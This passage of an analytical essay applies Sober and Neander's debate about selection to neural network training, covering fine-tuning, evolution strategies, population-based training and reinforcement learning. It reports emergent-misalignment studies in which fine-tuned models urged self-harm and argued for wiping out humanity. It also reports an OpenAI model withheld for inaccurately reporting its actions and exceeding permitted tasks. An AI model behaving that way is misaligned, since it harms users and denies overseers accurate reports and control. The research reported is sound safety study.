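Sober could accept all of this, because he denied that sorting individuals explains their traits, and a training run does not sort individuals. But a training run has no counterpart to W1, the step that extended his conclusion to every trait. Whether a different loss or different data would have given a network another trait is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between traits and between networks.

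### Copies of one model, trained differently

Engineers can copy a network exactly and train the copies differently, which no breeder can do with a giraffe. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training a model that has already had most of its training on a much smaller set of examples. The copies are separate networks, so neither is literally the other's unrealised future. But they start with identical weights, so each is excellent evidence of how the other would have turned out if their data had been swapped.

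In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve.

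They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. In another control, they kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a course on computer security. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, although the code was nearly the same. This suggests that the effect depended on the intention the data implied, since nobody had asked for insecure code in the original examples. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the questions. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6 per cent of the time on the 48 they had registered in advance.

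In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the comparison with more kinds of data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct and incorrect answers to them. They fine-tuned copies of the model on one kind of answer or the other, three times for each dataset with different seeds. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. Among models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took 75 per cent.

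Wang and colleagues then reversed the change. They trained a model misaligned by insecure code for 35 steps on secure code, with four examples in each step, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5 per cent, also in 35 steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour had not quite returned to its original level after 180 steps. A model that gains a trait in one stretch of training and loses it in the next is like a lizard that grows fat and then thin. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes training a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and questions whether the misalignment or its reversal is as robust as it had seemed.

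Later work has found the effect to be patchy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained copies of twelve open-weight models on either secure or insecure code and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code continued with tracking the person down with a gun. But only two of the twelve models became significantly more misaligned with insecure code than with secure code in both of the runs the researchers did for each.

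The most thorough comparison so far covers eight models and thirteen datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, matched twelve of the datasets with a harmless control that had the same questions but good answers. Each control run had the same settings and the same seed as its harmful twin, so the difference between them could not come from the random choices. The controls hardly changed the models. To measure the change in the others, the researchers asked how much of the available room for bad behaviour a model had used up:

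Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent after, Δ is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half. Averaged over the datasets and eight kinds of bad behaviour, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's change may be a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by almost seven percentage points.

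The figure for Qwen3.8-27B shows why the missing counterpart to W1 matters. The thirteen datasets made almost no difference to how often this model misbehaved, so its fine-tuning doesn't explain why it behaves well or badly. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have left the relevant parts of the model's unusual design unchanged. With Ministral, the data made a large difference. Similarly, warmth changes the number of facets in a normal fly's eye, but the size of the change depends on the fly's genes.

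Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on Betley's insecure code and on the version with the educational framing. The copies trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, and those trained on the educational version did so in 4.5 to 8 per cent. The contrast seen in GPT-4o was absent, or even reversed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning data can explain why a particular model is misaligned, but weaker evidence about which feature of the data is responsible.

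### How earlier steps change later ones

Neander's central claim was that earlier rounds of selection affect what later rounds can produce. The same is true of training steps, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output for the input 1 is 1. Let the loss be half the square of the error:

L = ½(1 − ab)².

The slope of the loss with respect to b is −a(1 − ab), so with a step size of 0.1, each step increases b by 0.1 × a × (1 − ab), which depends on the size of a.

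| a | b | Growth of b in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

When a is 0, the output is 0 whatever b is, so gradient descent doesn't change b. When a is 0.5, b grows almost five times as fast as when a is 0.1. The growth of a depends on b in the same way. If both start at 0.1, each gains 0.0099 in the first step. After 18 steps both have reached about 0.49, and each gains about 0.037 in the next step.

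This closely resembles Neander's A and B genes, since a has to grow before b can grow quickly, just as A2 had to spread before selection could strongly favour B2. But Neander's mechanism works by multiplying the copies of a gene in a population, whereas the two weights have no copies and the example involves no chance.

In the network, the growth of a changes what happens to b in that same network. This removes a gap in Neander's argument, which showed why some organism would have G3 but not why any particular one would. Walsh's lineage claim and individual claim differ because a lineage has many members. One run has only one network, so both claims would be about that network.

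In large models, the evidence for this sort of dependence is less direct. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. So the effect of fine-tuning depends partly on earlier training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints every few steps and found that misalignment usually came late. In one run of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task of writing insecure code by step 8, while its answers to other questions were still normal. This suggests that engineers can often avoid the problem by stopping early, but the order alone does not show that the misalignment depended on learning the task first.

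Nadaf studied a model that represents a piece of text at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers. He gave it identical text under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the numbers differed. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, which were much the same whether the text was about code or a topic such as sport. He then fine-tuned the model while continually removing those directions from its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Broad misalignment in this model thus seems to depend on something that was there before fine-tuning began. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and the result comes from one model and a single author.

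### Whether each checkpoint is a new individual

The argument so far treats N as a single network that lasts from the first step to the last. Someone could object that a network is identical to its weights, so every step replaces it with a slightly different network. A run of a million steps would then be a line of descent a million generations long. With a different loss, the last network in the line would have had different ancestors. If origin essentialism holds for networks, it would therefore have been a different network, and Sober's argument would apply again.

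Counting each new set of weights as a new network conflicts with how we normally treat gradual change. A lizard's cells change from day to day, but the same lizard can grow fat, and the person who finishes a half-marathon can be the person who decided to train for it. A training step usually changes each weight only slightly and overwrites the old value. If an engineer instead replaced every weight at once with those of an unrelated network, we would say that a different network was now running on the machine. This contrast supports the view that a network remains the same one through ordinary training steps.

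Saved checkpoints complicate the idea that a training run is the development of one network. An engineer can save the network at step 500, continue training it, and later start a different run from the saved copy. The two resulting networks have equally good claims to be the one that existed at step 500, as do two amoebas after one divides. Many fine-tuning experiments instead use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights that engineers can remove. We may not be able to say which branch is the original, but we can still say what each would have been like if trained on the other's data.

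Even if we count every step as a new generation, there is no selection in the narrow sense, because each generation has one member and each member has exactly one successor. The covariance between a trait and the number of offspring in the Price equation is therefore zero. When the weight in the one-weight example goes from 1 to 1.8, the whole change of 0.8 falls in the second term, the difference between parent and offspring. Training would be like a mutagen that alters every offspring in a useful direction. Sober never denied that a mutation could explain why an organism has a trait its parent lacked.

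The objection does change which steps explain what. If each checkpoint were a separate individual, the last step would explain only the tiny difference between the final network and its parent, and inheritance would account for everything else. We would have no direct answer to why the final network is polite, only a million small answers about a million networks. Most people who ask that question want to know about the run as a whole, which is a good reason to count all the checkpoints as one network.

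### Training by trial and error

A different objection is that gradient descent may be a kind of selection in disguise. In the 1990s, physicists showed that two ways of simulating a moving particle agree when the moves are small. One proposes random moves and accepts or rejects them, and the other pushes the particle downhill with some random jostling. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, carried this result over to neural networks. Their procedure has four steps:

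1. Start with a network and measure its loss, U.
2. Add a small random number to every weight. The random numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread σ.
3. Keep the change with probability min(1, e<sup>−βΔU</sup>), where ΔU is the resulting change in the loss, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

β determines how strict the test is. If β is infinite, the program keeps only changes that do not raise the loss. If β is finite, it sometimes keeps a change that raises it. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when σ is very small and β is finite, the weights move on average exactly as in gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. When β is infinite, the weights still move on average straight down the slope, but their speed no longer depends on how steep it is.

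In our one-weight example, w starts at 1 and the loss is 16. A random change of +0.1 lowers the loss to 14.44, so the program keeps it. A change of −0.1 would raise the loss to 17.64, so the program undoes it. With σ = 0.1, the program undoes about half of all changes, and w rises by about 0.04 per try on average. Gradient descent also raises w, but it gets the direction from the slope, without trying out changes. In a test on a network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 trial-and-error runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The two no longer match when the random changes are large.

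The proof that gradient descent is nearly equivalent to trial and error is about where the weights go, and two processes can take the weights along the same path in different ways. Trial and error makes variants and rejects some of them, while gradient descent makes no rejected variants. So even if trial and error is selection, the proof does not show that Sober's claim about selection applies to gradient descent.

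More importantly, Sober's argument also fails for this kind of trial and error. Whitelam and colleagues note that their result needs only a single copy of the network, not "a population of individuals". If we change the loss, the program keeps different changes, and the same network ends up with different weights. The process resembles conditioning as Skinner described it, in which the animal that makes the responses survives and acquires a habit.

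We can also treat each trial version as a separate individual. The test then does not explain why a given version has its weights, since a random change to its predecessor produced them before the test took place. Sober's classroom analogy is right about the versions, but it is compatible with the claim that the test explains why the network on the machine, which has kept some changes and lost others, now has w close to 3 rather than 5. The proof does not cover methods that keep many networks in competition with each other.

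### What "it is there because it lowered the loss" explains

Researchers often find circuits in trained networks, groups of weights that together do a recognisable job, such as tracking whether a quotation is still open. They may say that a circuit is there because it lowered the loss. This explanation has the form of Wright's definition of a function. Cummins's point about hearts and vacuoles threatened that definition, because what an organ does cannot change the genetic plan behind it.

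That objection does not apply to a circuit. A circuit's behavior at step 500 affects the loss at that step, and the loss affects how the circuit's weights change next. If the trainers had used a loss that the circuit did not help to lower, this same network would probably have lacked it. So the claim can explain why this network has the circuit rather than lacking it, whereas Neander's account of functions could not explain why a single cell has a vacuole. The claim is closer to Dretske's account of the rat's habit.

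The claim is a little loose, however, because gradient descent responds only to whether a small change in each weight would lower the loss, given all the other weights at the time. It does not compare a network that has a circuit with one that lacks it. In the two-weight example, a large b would be very useful if a were large too, but b does not grow while a is 0. It would be more accurate to say that the circuit is there because small increases in its strength lowered the loss at the steps when it grew. It may no longer be useful, just as a moth can go on diving after the bats have died out.

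A network can acquire behaviour that never lowered its loss. The model in Betley's experiment gave malicious answers to questions about, say, ruling the world, but its training examples of insecure code included no such questions, so giving those answers never lowered the loss. To explain this, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character early in training, including unpleasant ones. Strengthening an unpleasant character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss when the training examples are bad advice. The character's other behaviour is strengthened too, just as dark coats could spread among the wolves if long-legged wolves tended to have them.

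Researchers have some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest in toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It had become more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Artificially raising it made the original model misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with features in four models whose weights are public, and made previously well-behaved models misaligned at rates of up to 62 per cent. They traced the features to stories on the web about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on made-up questions and answers based on the same stories did.

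Such interventions show what a feature does in the network now, which is a function in Cummins's sense. By themselves, they don't show that the feature became strong because strengthening it lowered the loss. To show that, researchers would have to follow the feature through the run, measure how much it helped at various checkpoints, and ideally repeat the run with data on which it did not help. The comparison between correct and incorrect advice provides some evidence, since the feature grew stronger only with the incorrect advice.

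Cummins's other point, about vacuoles and cell walls, still holds. Lowering the loss does not explain why a network has one circuit rather than another that would lower it equally well. In the two-weight example, the loss is zero whenever ab = 1. If a and b both start at 0.1, both end at 1. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 0.1, they end at about 1.06 and 0.95, and if both start at −0.1, both end at −1. In each case, the loss explains why the product is 1. To explain why a particular network has one pair of weights rather than another, we also have to know its starting weights.

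## Where candidates compete in AI training

In a single run of gradient descent, one network changes and nothing competes with it. But engineers usually train more than one network, compare the results, and keep only some of them. In some methods they copy the winners and train the copies further. Many language models also learn by giving several answers to the same question, after which the training program makes the better answers more likely. Whether Sober's argument or Neander's applies to these procedures depends on whether the candidates are networks or answers, and on whether sorting them changes something that already exists.

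### Choosing among finished networks

The simplest procedure is to train several networks and keep the best. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared their own training method with standard ones. The standard methods worked badly unless two settings that engineers fix before a run were just right, so for each model the researchers tried a small grid of values and kept the combination that performed best.

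This choice explains why the networks in the comparison came from good settings rather than bad ones. It doesn't explain why any one of them can do arithmetic, because that network could already do arithmetic before the comparison. Sober's classroom example applies both to this choice and to a company that releases the most polite of ten networks trained from different seeds.

It does not fit the choice of a checkpoint quite as well, because the candidates are stages of one network. Schreiber and Goldstein's copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, went bad only after step 8 of its training on insecure code. If engineers stop such a run at step 8, their decision helps to explain why the network is well behaved, since it would have gone bad if they had continued. If they finish the run and go back to a copy they saved at step 8, their choice explains only why they are using that copy, because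 it already behaved well when they saved it.

Choosing the best settings can also do more than sort candidates if engineers then use those settings to fine-tune another model. That model exists before its fine-tuning begins, and it would have turned out differently with other settings. The competition among the earlier runs therefore partly explains its traits, much as the animals that ate the sweeter plants partly explain why a caterpillar was bitter.

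### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

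OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra explains why the public has the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, but not why GPT-6.1 Astra oversteps its permissions. It did so in tests before OpenAI made the decision, and it would presumably have done the same after a release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the problem.

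The cause probably lies in how OpenAI trained the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. Perhaps the training that made it more persistent also made it less likely to stop and ask. That would be a developmental explanation, but OpenAI had not confirmed it, and the press accounts rely on an interview in The Wall Street Journal rather than on published test results.

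A release decision is also evidence only of what the tests behind it can detect. GPT-6 Astra was released publicly, yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

But tests can affect a model's later behaviour. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI will continue to refine the underlying model. If its researchers use the failed tests to decide how to train that model further, and it improves, the tests will be part of the explanation. It is as if the school had turned a child away with a list of the words he got wrong, and he had learned them at home.

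### Copying the winners

Having many candidates does not make selection cumulative. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RandOpt, a method by Gan and Isola that makes many copies of a trained language model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on a few examples. The program draws the noise before it scores the copies, so the scores cannot affect the noise. This is single-step selection, and Sober's conclusion applies to every copy.

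Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, repeats the sorting. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, use it to improve models that have already had their main training. Eight learners train at the same time, each consisting of a network, its settings and the machines that run it. From time to time each learner takes a test and compares its score with those of learners that have used about as much computing time. If it is in the bottom quarter, one of three things happens:

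- If it is close to the leader, it carries on unchanged.
- If it is some way behind, the program randomly alters some of its settings but leaves its weights alone.
- If it is far behind, it takes over the weights of one of the strongest learners, along with a mixture of both learners' settings, some of which the program then alters.

Xu and colleagues compared this population with eight learners that trained separately for the same time, 66 hours each on three sets of tasks and 90 on a fourth. The population had the higher average score on all four. When both groups started with poor settings on a set of puzzles, the separate learners lost their early gains while the population kept improving. The population did worse without random changes to its settings, which fits Godfrey-Smith's point that selection can keep good variants but cannot produce new ones.

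A small calculation shows why copying helps. Suppose a skill takes three improvements, which have to come in order, and each learner has a 1-in-10 chance per round of making the next one. If the eight learners train separately, it takes nearly 12 rounds on average for one of them to make all three. If they all copy any learner that makes an improvement, it takes a little over 5 rounds on average, and all eight then have the skill. Copying lets all eight learners try for the next improvement, instead of only the one that made the last, much as the spread of G2 multiplied the chances of G3 in Neander's example.

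So Neander is right that selection can help to create a skill here. It is less clear that selection explains why a particular network has the skill. Suppose learner 6 falls far behind and copies learner 2's weights. If a network lasts only as long as its weights change gradually, a copy of network 2 has replaced the old network 6. That copy has the skill because network 2 had it. If the test had favoured something else, this copy might never have existed, so Sober's argument applies to it as it does to the giraffe.

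But "learner 6" can also mean the place in the population, which has its own machines and, in Xu and colleagues' system, keeps its own clock when it receives new weights. In that sense, learner 6 would have kept its poor weights if it had not fallen behind, so selection does explain why it has good ones. Lewens asked what Matthen's containers for genes could be. In population-based training, they are the places in the population. Still, people who ask why a model is good at puzzles usually want to know about the network, not the machines it ran on.

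The milder penalty gives the Positive View a better example. A learner that is only somewhat behind keeps its weights but gets new settings, and whether this happens depends on how well the others are doing. If the leader had done worse, the gap might have been too small to trigger the change, and the same network would have kept its old settings and probably turned out differently. Competition from other networks has changed an existing one, as the death of x's uncle changed her by leaving her more to eat.

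### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also test many variants of a network, but they combine the variants instead of picking a winner. Researchers have used the method since the 1970s. Qiu and colleagues say that they were the first to apply it successfully to all the weights of large language models, which number in the billions. Each round has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the current weights, θ, and add random noise to each. Copy n gets the noise ε<sub>n</sub> multiplied by a small number, σ.
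2. Give every copy the same questions and record its average reward, R<sub>n</sub>.
3. Turn the rewards into scores, Z<sub>n</sub>, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Move the current weights by the average of the noises, each multiplied by its copy's score:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> + α × (1/N) × Σ Z<sub>n</sub>ε<sub>n</sub>.

Here α is the step size. We can try the rule on the network with one weight, w, which starts at 1 and should reach 3. Let σ and α both be 0.1, let the reward be minus the loss, and suppose the noise for four copies is 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

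| Noise | Weight of the copy | Loss | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 14.44 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 15.21 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 16.81 | −0.62 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 17.64 | −1.28 | 1.28 |

The last column averages 0.79, so w moves from 1 to about 1.08. None of the four copies had that weight. The two worst copies contributed as much to the move as the two best, because a negative score multiplied by negative noise is positive. This differs from natural selection, where a wolf that dies without offspring contributes nothing to the next generation.

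The next round's copies will be scattered around 1.08 instead of 1, so earlier rounds affect which variants are likely to turn up later. This is cumulative selection as Neander defined it. A single round would practically never produce a copy with a weight of 3, since the noise would have to be twenty times its typical size. At the pace of the first round, the method reaches 3 in about 25 rounds.

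It also avoids Sober's objection to her, because one network lasts throughout training. Qiu and colleagues' program adds the noise to the model's own weights, tests the model and then subtracts the noise, so it keeps no separate copies. A different reward would have moved the same network to different weights, as in Whitelam and colleagues' trial and error, although Sober is still right about each brief variant.

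The method works surprisingly well on language models. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per round, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was a puzzle called Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 10 per cent of the puzzles before this training and 60.5 per cent after it. The best result with reinforcement learning was 32.5 per cent. The gap was much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, which solved 16.8 per cent after this training and 14.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

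Others have since taken up the method. It needs only a reward for each copy's behaviour as a whole, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it with a reward that depends on how two of a model's answers fit together. *DART-ES* (2026) keeps the basic step but accounts for how difficult the training questions are. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the method is meant to maximize the average reward over all the noisy copies, so it should favour weights whose close neighbours also do well.

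### Selection among answers

In reinforcement learning, the candidates are usually a single network's answers. The network answers a question several times, a program rates the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, which might contain eight answers.

We can think of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers as shares of a population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this "population-policy equivalence" to a 2015 survey by Bloembergen and colleagues. A policy is a model's rule for choosing what to do. With the right kind of training step, the shares change according to the same equation as the shares of different types of organism under selection.

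Suppose the model gives each possible answer i a number y<sub>i</sub>, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>y<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>y<sub>j</sub></sup>.

If answer i earns reward r<sub>i</sub>, the average reward is r̄ = Σ p<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>. The slope of r̄ with respect to the logit y<sub>i</sub> is p<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − r̄). The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to this slope, so it changes the logits of rare answers slowly.

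The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the logits. To make this correction we multiply the slopes by the inverse of a matrix, F, which has the entry p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) for each answer i paired with itself and −p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub> for each pair of different answers. The slopes are themselves F multiplied by the list of rewards, so the correction leaves just the rewards. (Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but for the same reason this does no harm.) Each logit therefore grows at the rate r<sub>i</sub>, and the probabilities change at the rate

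dp<sub>i</sub>/dt = p<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − r̄).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for selection among types. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give this derivation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the version for separate steps:

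p<sub>i</sub>′ = p<sub>i</sub>e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup>.

It is the rule for the wolves' shares, with e<sup>r</sup> in place of the average number of offspring.

Evolution strategies are similarly connected to selection. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, showed that if a population's traits always follow a bell curve, the replicator equations move the population along the natural gradient of its average fitness.

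In this example, the model gives the three possible answers to a question, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only C earns a reward, of 1, so each update multiplies C's weight by e, about 2.72, and the program then rescales all three weights to add up to 1. The last column shows two steps of the ordinary policy gradient with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Start | After one update | After two updates | After two ordinary updates |
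|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.700 | 0.597 | 0.427 | 0.659 |
| B | 0 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.122 | 0.209 |
| C | 1 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.451 | 0.132 |

After two updates, C has gone from the rarest answer to the most common. A and B have both become less common, but their ratio is still 7 to 2 because they received the same reward. No A has turned into a C, just as no short-legged wolf grew long legs.

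But the network that gives the answers has changed. If B had earned the reward instead, the same network would have given B about 65 per cent of the time after two updates. So selection among answers explains why this network now favours C rather than B, just as food explained why the rat mostly pressed the left lever.

Under the ordinary policy gradient, C is still at only 13 per cent, and B has become slightly more common despite receiving no reward, because the method lowers A's larger probability much more sharply. Hennes and colleagues therefore proposed a small change that makes the method match the replicator equation. In practice, training also differs from selection because answers share the same weights. Making one answer more likely can change the model's answers to other questions, whereas breeding long-legged wolves in one valley does not change the wolves in the next.

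### Answers that never come up

Reward acts only on answers that the model gives, so an answer that never appears has no effect on training, however large its reward would have been. In the replicator equation, a share of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but they can make it so rare that it never appears. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, and the program samples eight answers on each of 1,000 visits to the question, the chance of seeing it at all is about 0.8 per cent.

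An answer too unlikely to be sampled can still become more likely indirectly. Its probability rises a little whenever other answers become less likely, and rewarding a partly correct answer may strengthen weights that the fully correct one also depends on. Once the answer is likely enough to be sampled, training can reward it directly. This applies Neander's reasoning to a single network.

Selection can also reduce the variety it acts on. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies on mathematics and other tests. On average, GRPO improved a model's first attempt more. But with 16 or 32 attempts, the models trained by evolution strategies were more likely to get at least one right. In one set of experiments, the model did worse after GRPO than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.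 Ba and colleagues suggest that GRPO concentrates probability on fewer ways of reaching a correct answer.

### A network with two ways of answering

The candidates can also be whole patterns of behaviour that a network already has. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model on 1,500 examples from two invented characters. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Afterwards, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

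They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. It came to reply as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, although this stage of training included no B questions. In Sober's terms, there was selection for answering A questions correctly and selection of refusing B questions, because Alice did both. When the researchers trained the model on B questions instead, it came to reply as Bob. The reward therefore explains why a particular model ended up as Alice rather than Bob.

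In another experiment, the model began with three patterns of behaviour. In each, it answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the 2025 pattern the most common, and further training on 2026 questions then made the 2026 pattern the most common. The model didn't answer questions labelled 2027 under any of the patterns, and its accuracy on those stayed at zero throughout.

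## Training as drawing one network from many possible ones

A network's architecture, its plan of layers and connections, allows a vast number of input-output functions. The training data rule out most of them, and the random seed helps determine which of the rest the trained network computes. Some researchers therefore describe a training run as drawing one network at random from all those that fit the data.

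This description grew out of attempts to explain why trained networks usually do well on new images, which researchers call generalising. Networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, and they can even learn randomly labelled images, so a network could in principle get every training image right and most new images wrong. One explanation is that gradient descent favours weights that generalise. Another is that most settings of the weights that fit the data also generalise, so almost any method of finding one would work.

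### Three probabilities

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, distinguish three probabilities for an input-output function f and a training set S:

- P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f.
- P<sub>B</sub>(f|S) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it gets everything in S right.
- P<sub>OPT</sub>(f|S) is the probability that a training run that fits S ends with a network that computes f.

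The B stands for Bayes, whose rule connects the first two. If f fits S, then

P<sub>B</sub>(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. If f does not fit S, P<sub>B</sub>(f|S) is zero.

Suppose we draw 1,000 random networks, and 600 of them compute f<sub>1</sub>, 300 compute f<sub>2</sub> and 100 compute f<sub>3</sub>. Only f<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> fit the training data, so P(S) is 0.4, and P<sub>B</sub> is 0.75 for f<sub>2</sub> and 0.25 for f<sub>3</sub>. To find P<sub>OPT</sub>, we would train all 1,000 networks, including the 600 that start out computing f<sub>1</sub>. If 900 end up computing f<sub>2</sub> and 100 end up computing f<sub>3</sub>, P<sub>OPT</sub> is 0.9 for f<sub>2</sub> and 0.1 for f<sub>3</sub>. Mingard and colleagues describe P<sub>OPT</sub> as the size of a function's "basin of attraction", the set of starting weights from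 which training leads to that function.

If P<sub>OPT</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are nearly equal, gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would find it among the networks that fit the training data. The tendency to generalise would then come mainly from the architecture.

### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues trained a network to label handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection as even or odd. They trained it on 10,000 digits until it got them all right, then recorded its answers to 100 new ones. They did this a million times from different random starts. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, which allows 2<sup>100</sup> functions, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

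Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 digits would take far too long, so they estimated P<sub>B</sub> by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact when a network's layers are infinitely wide.

The two sets of results were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each. The 913 functions that appeared in both accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the samples. The average error on the new digits was 1.88 per cent after training and 1.61 per cent for the samples. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reported similar agreement on a simpler task.

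For most of these functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. That is close on a scale that runs down to 10<sup>−30</sup>, but it could still be the difference between a result that appears in 2 per cent of runs and one that appears in 15 per cent. Networks that agree on 100 digits may also disagree on others. Later critics, including Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the approximation does not directly apply to networks of ordinary width.

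### Guess and check

Other researchers have used a method called guess-and-check, which draws a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training data, and repeats until a network gets everything right. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), compared this method with ordinary training on very small training sets and found that the resulting networks did about equally well on new data. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise badly.

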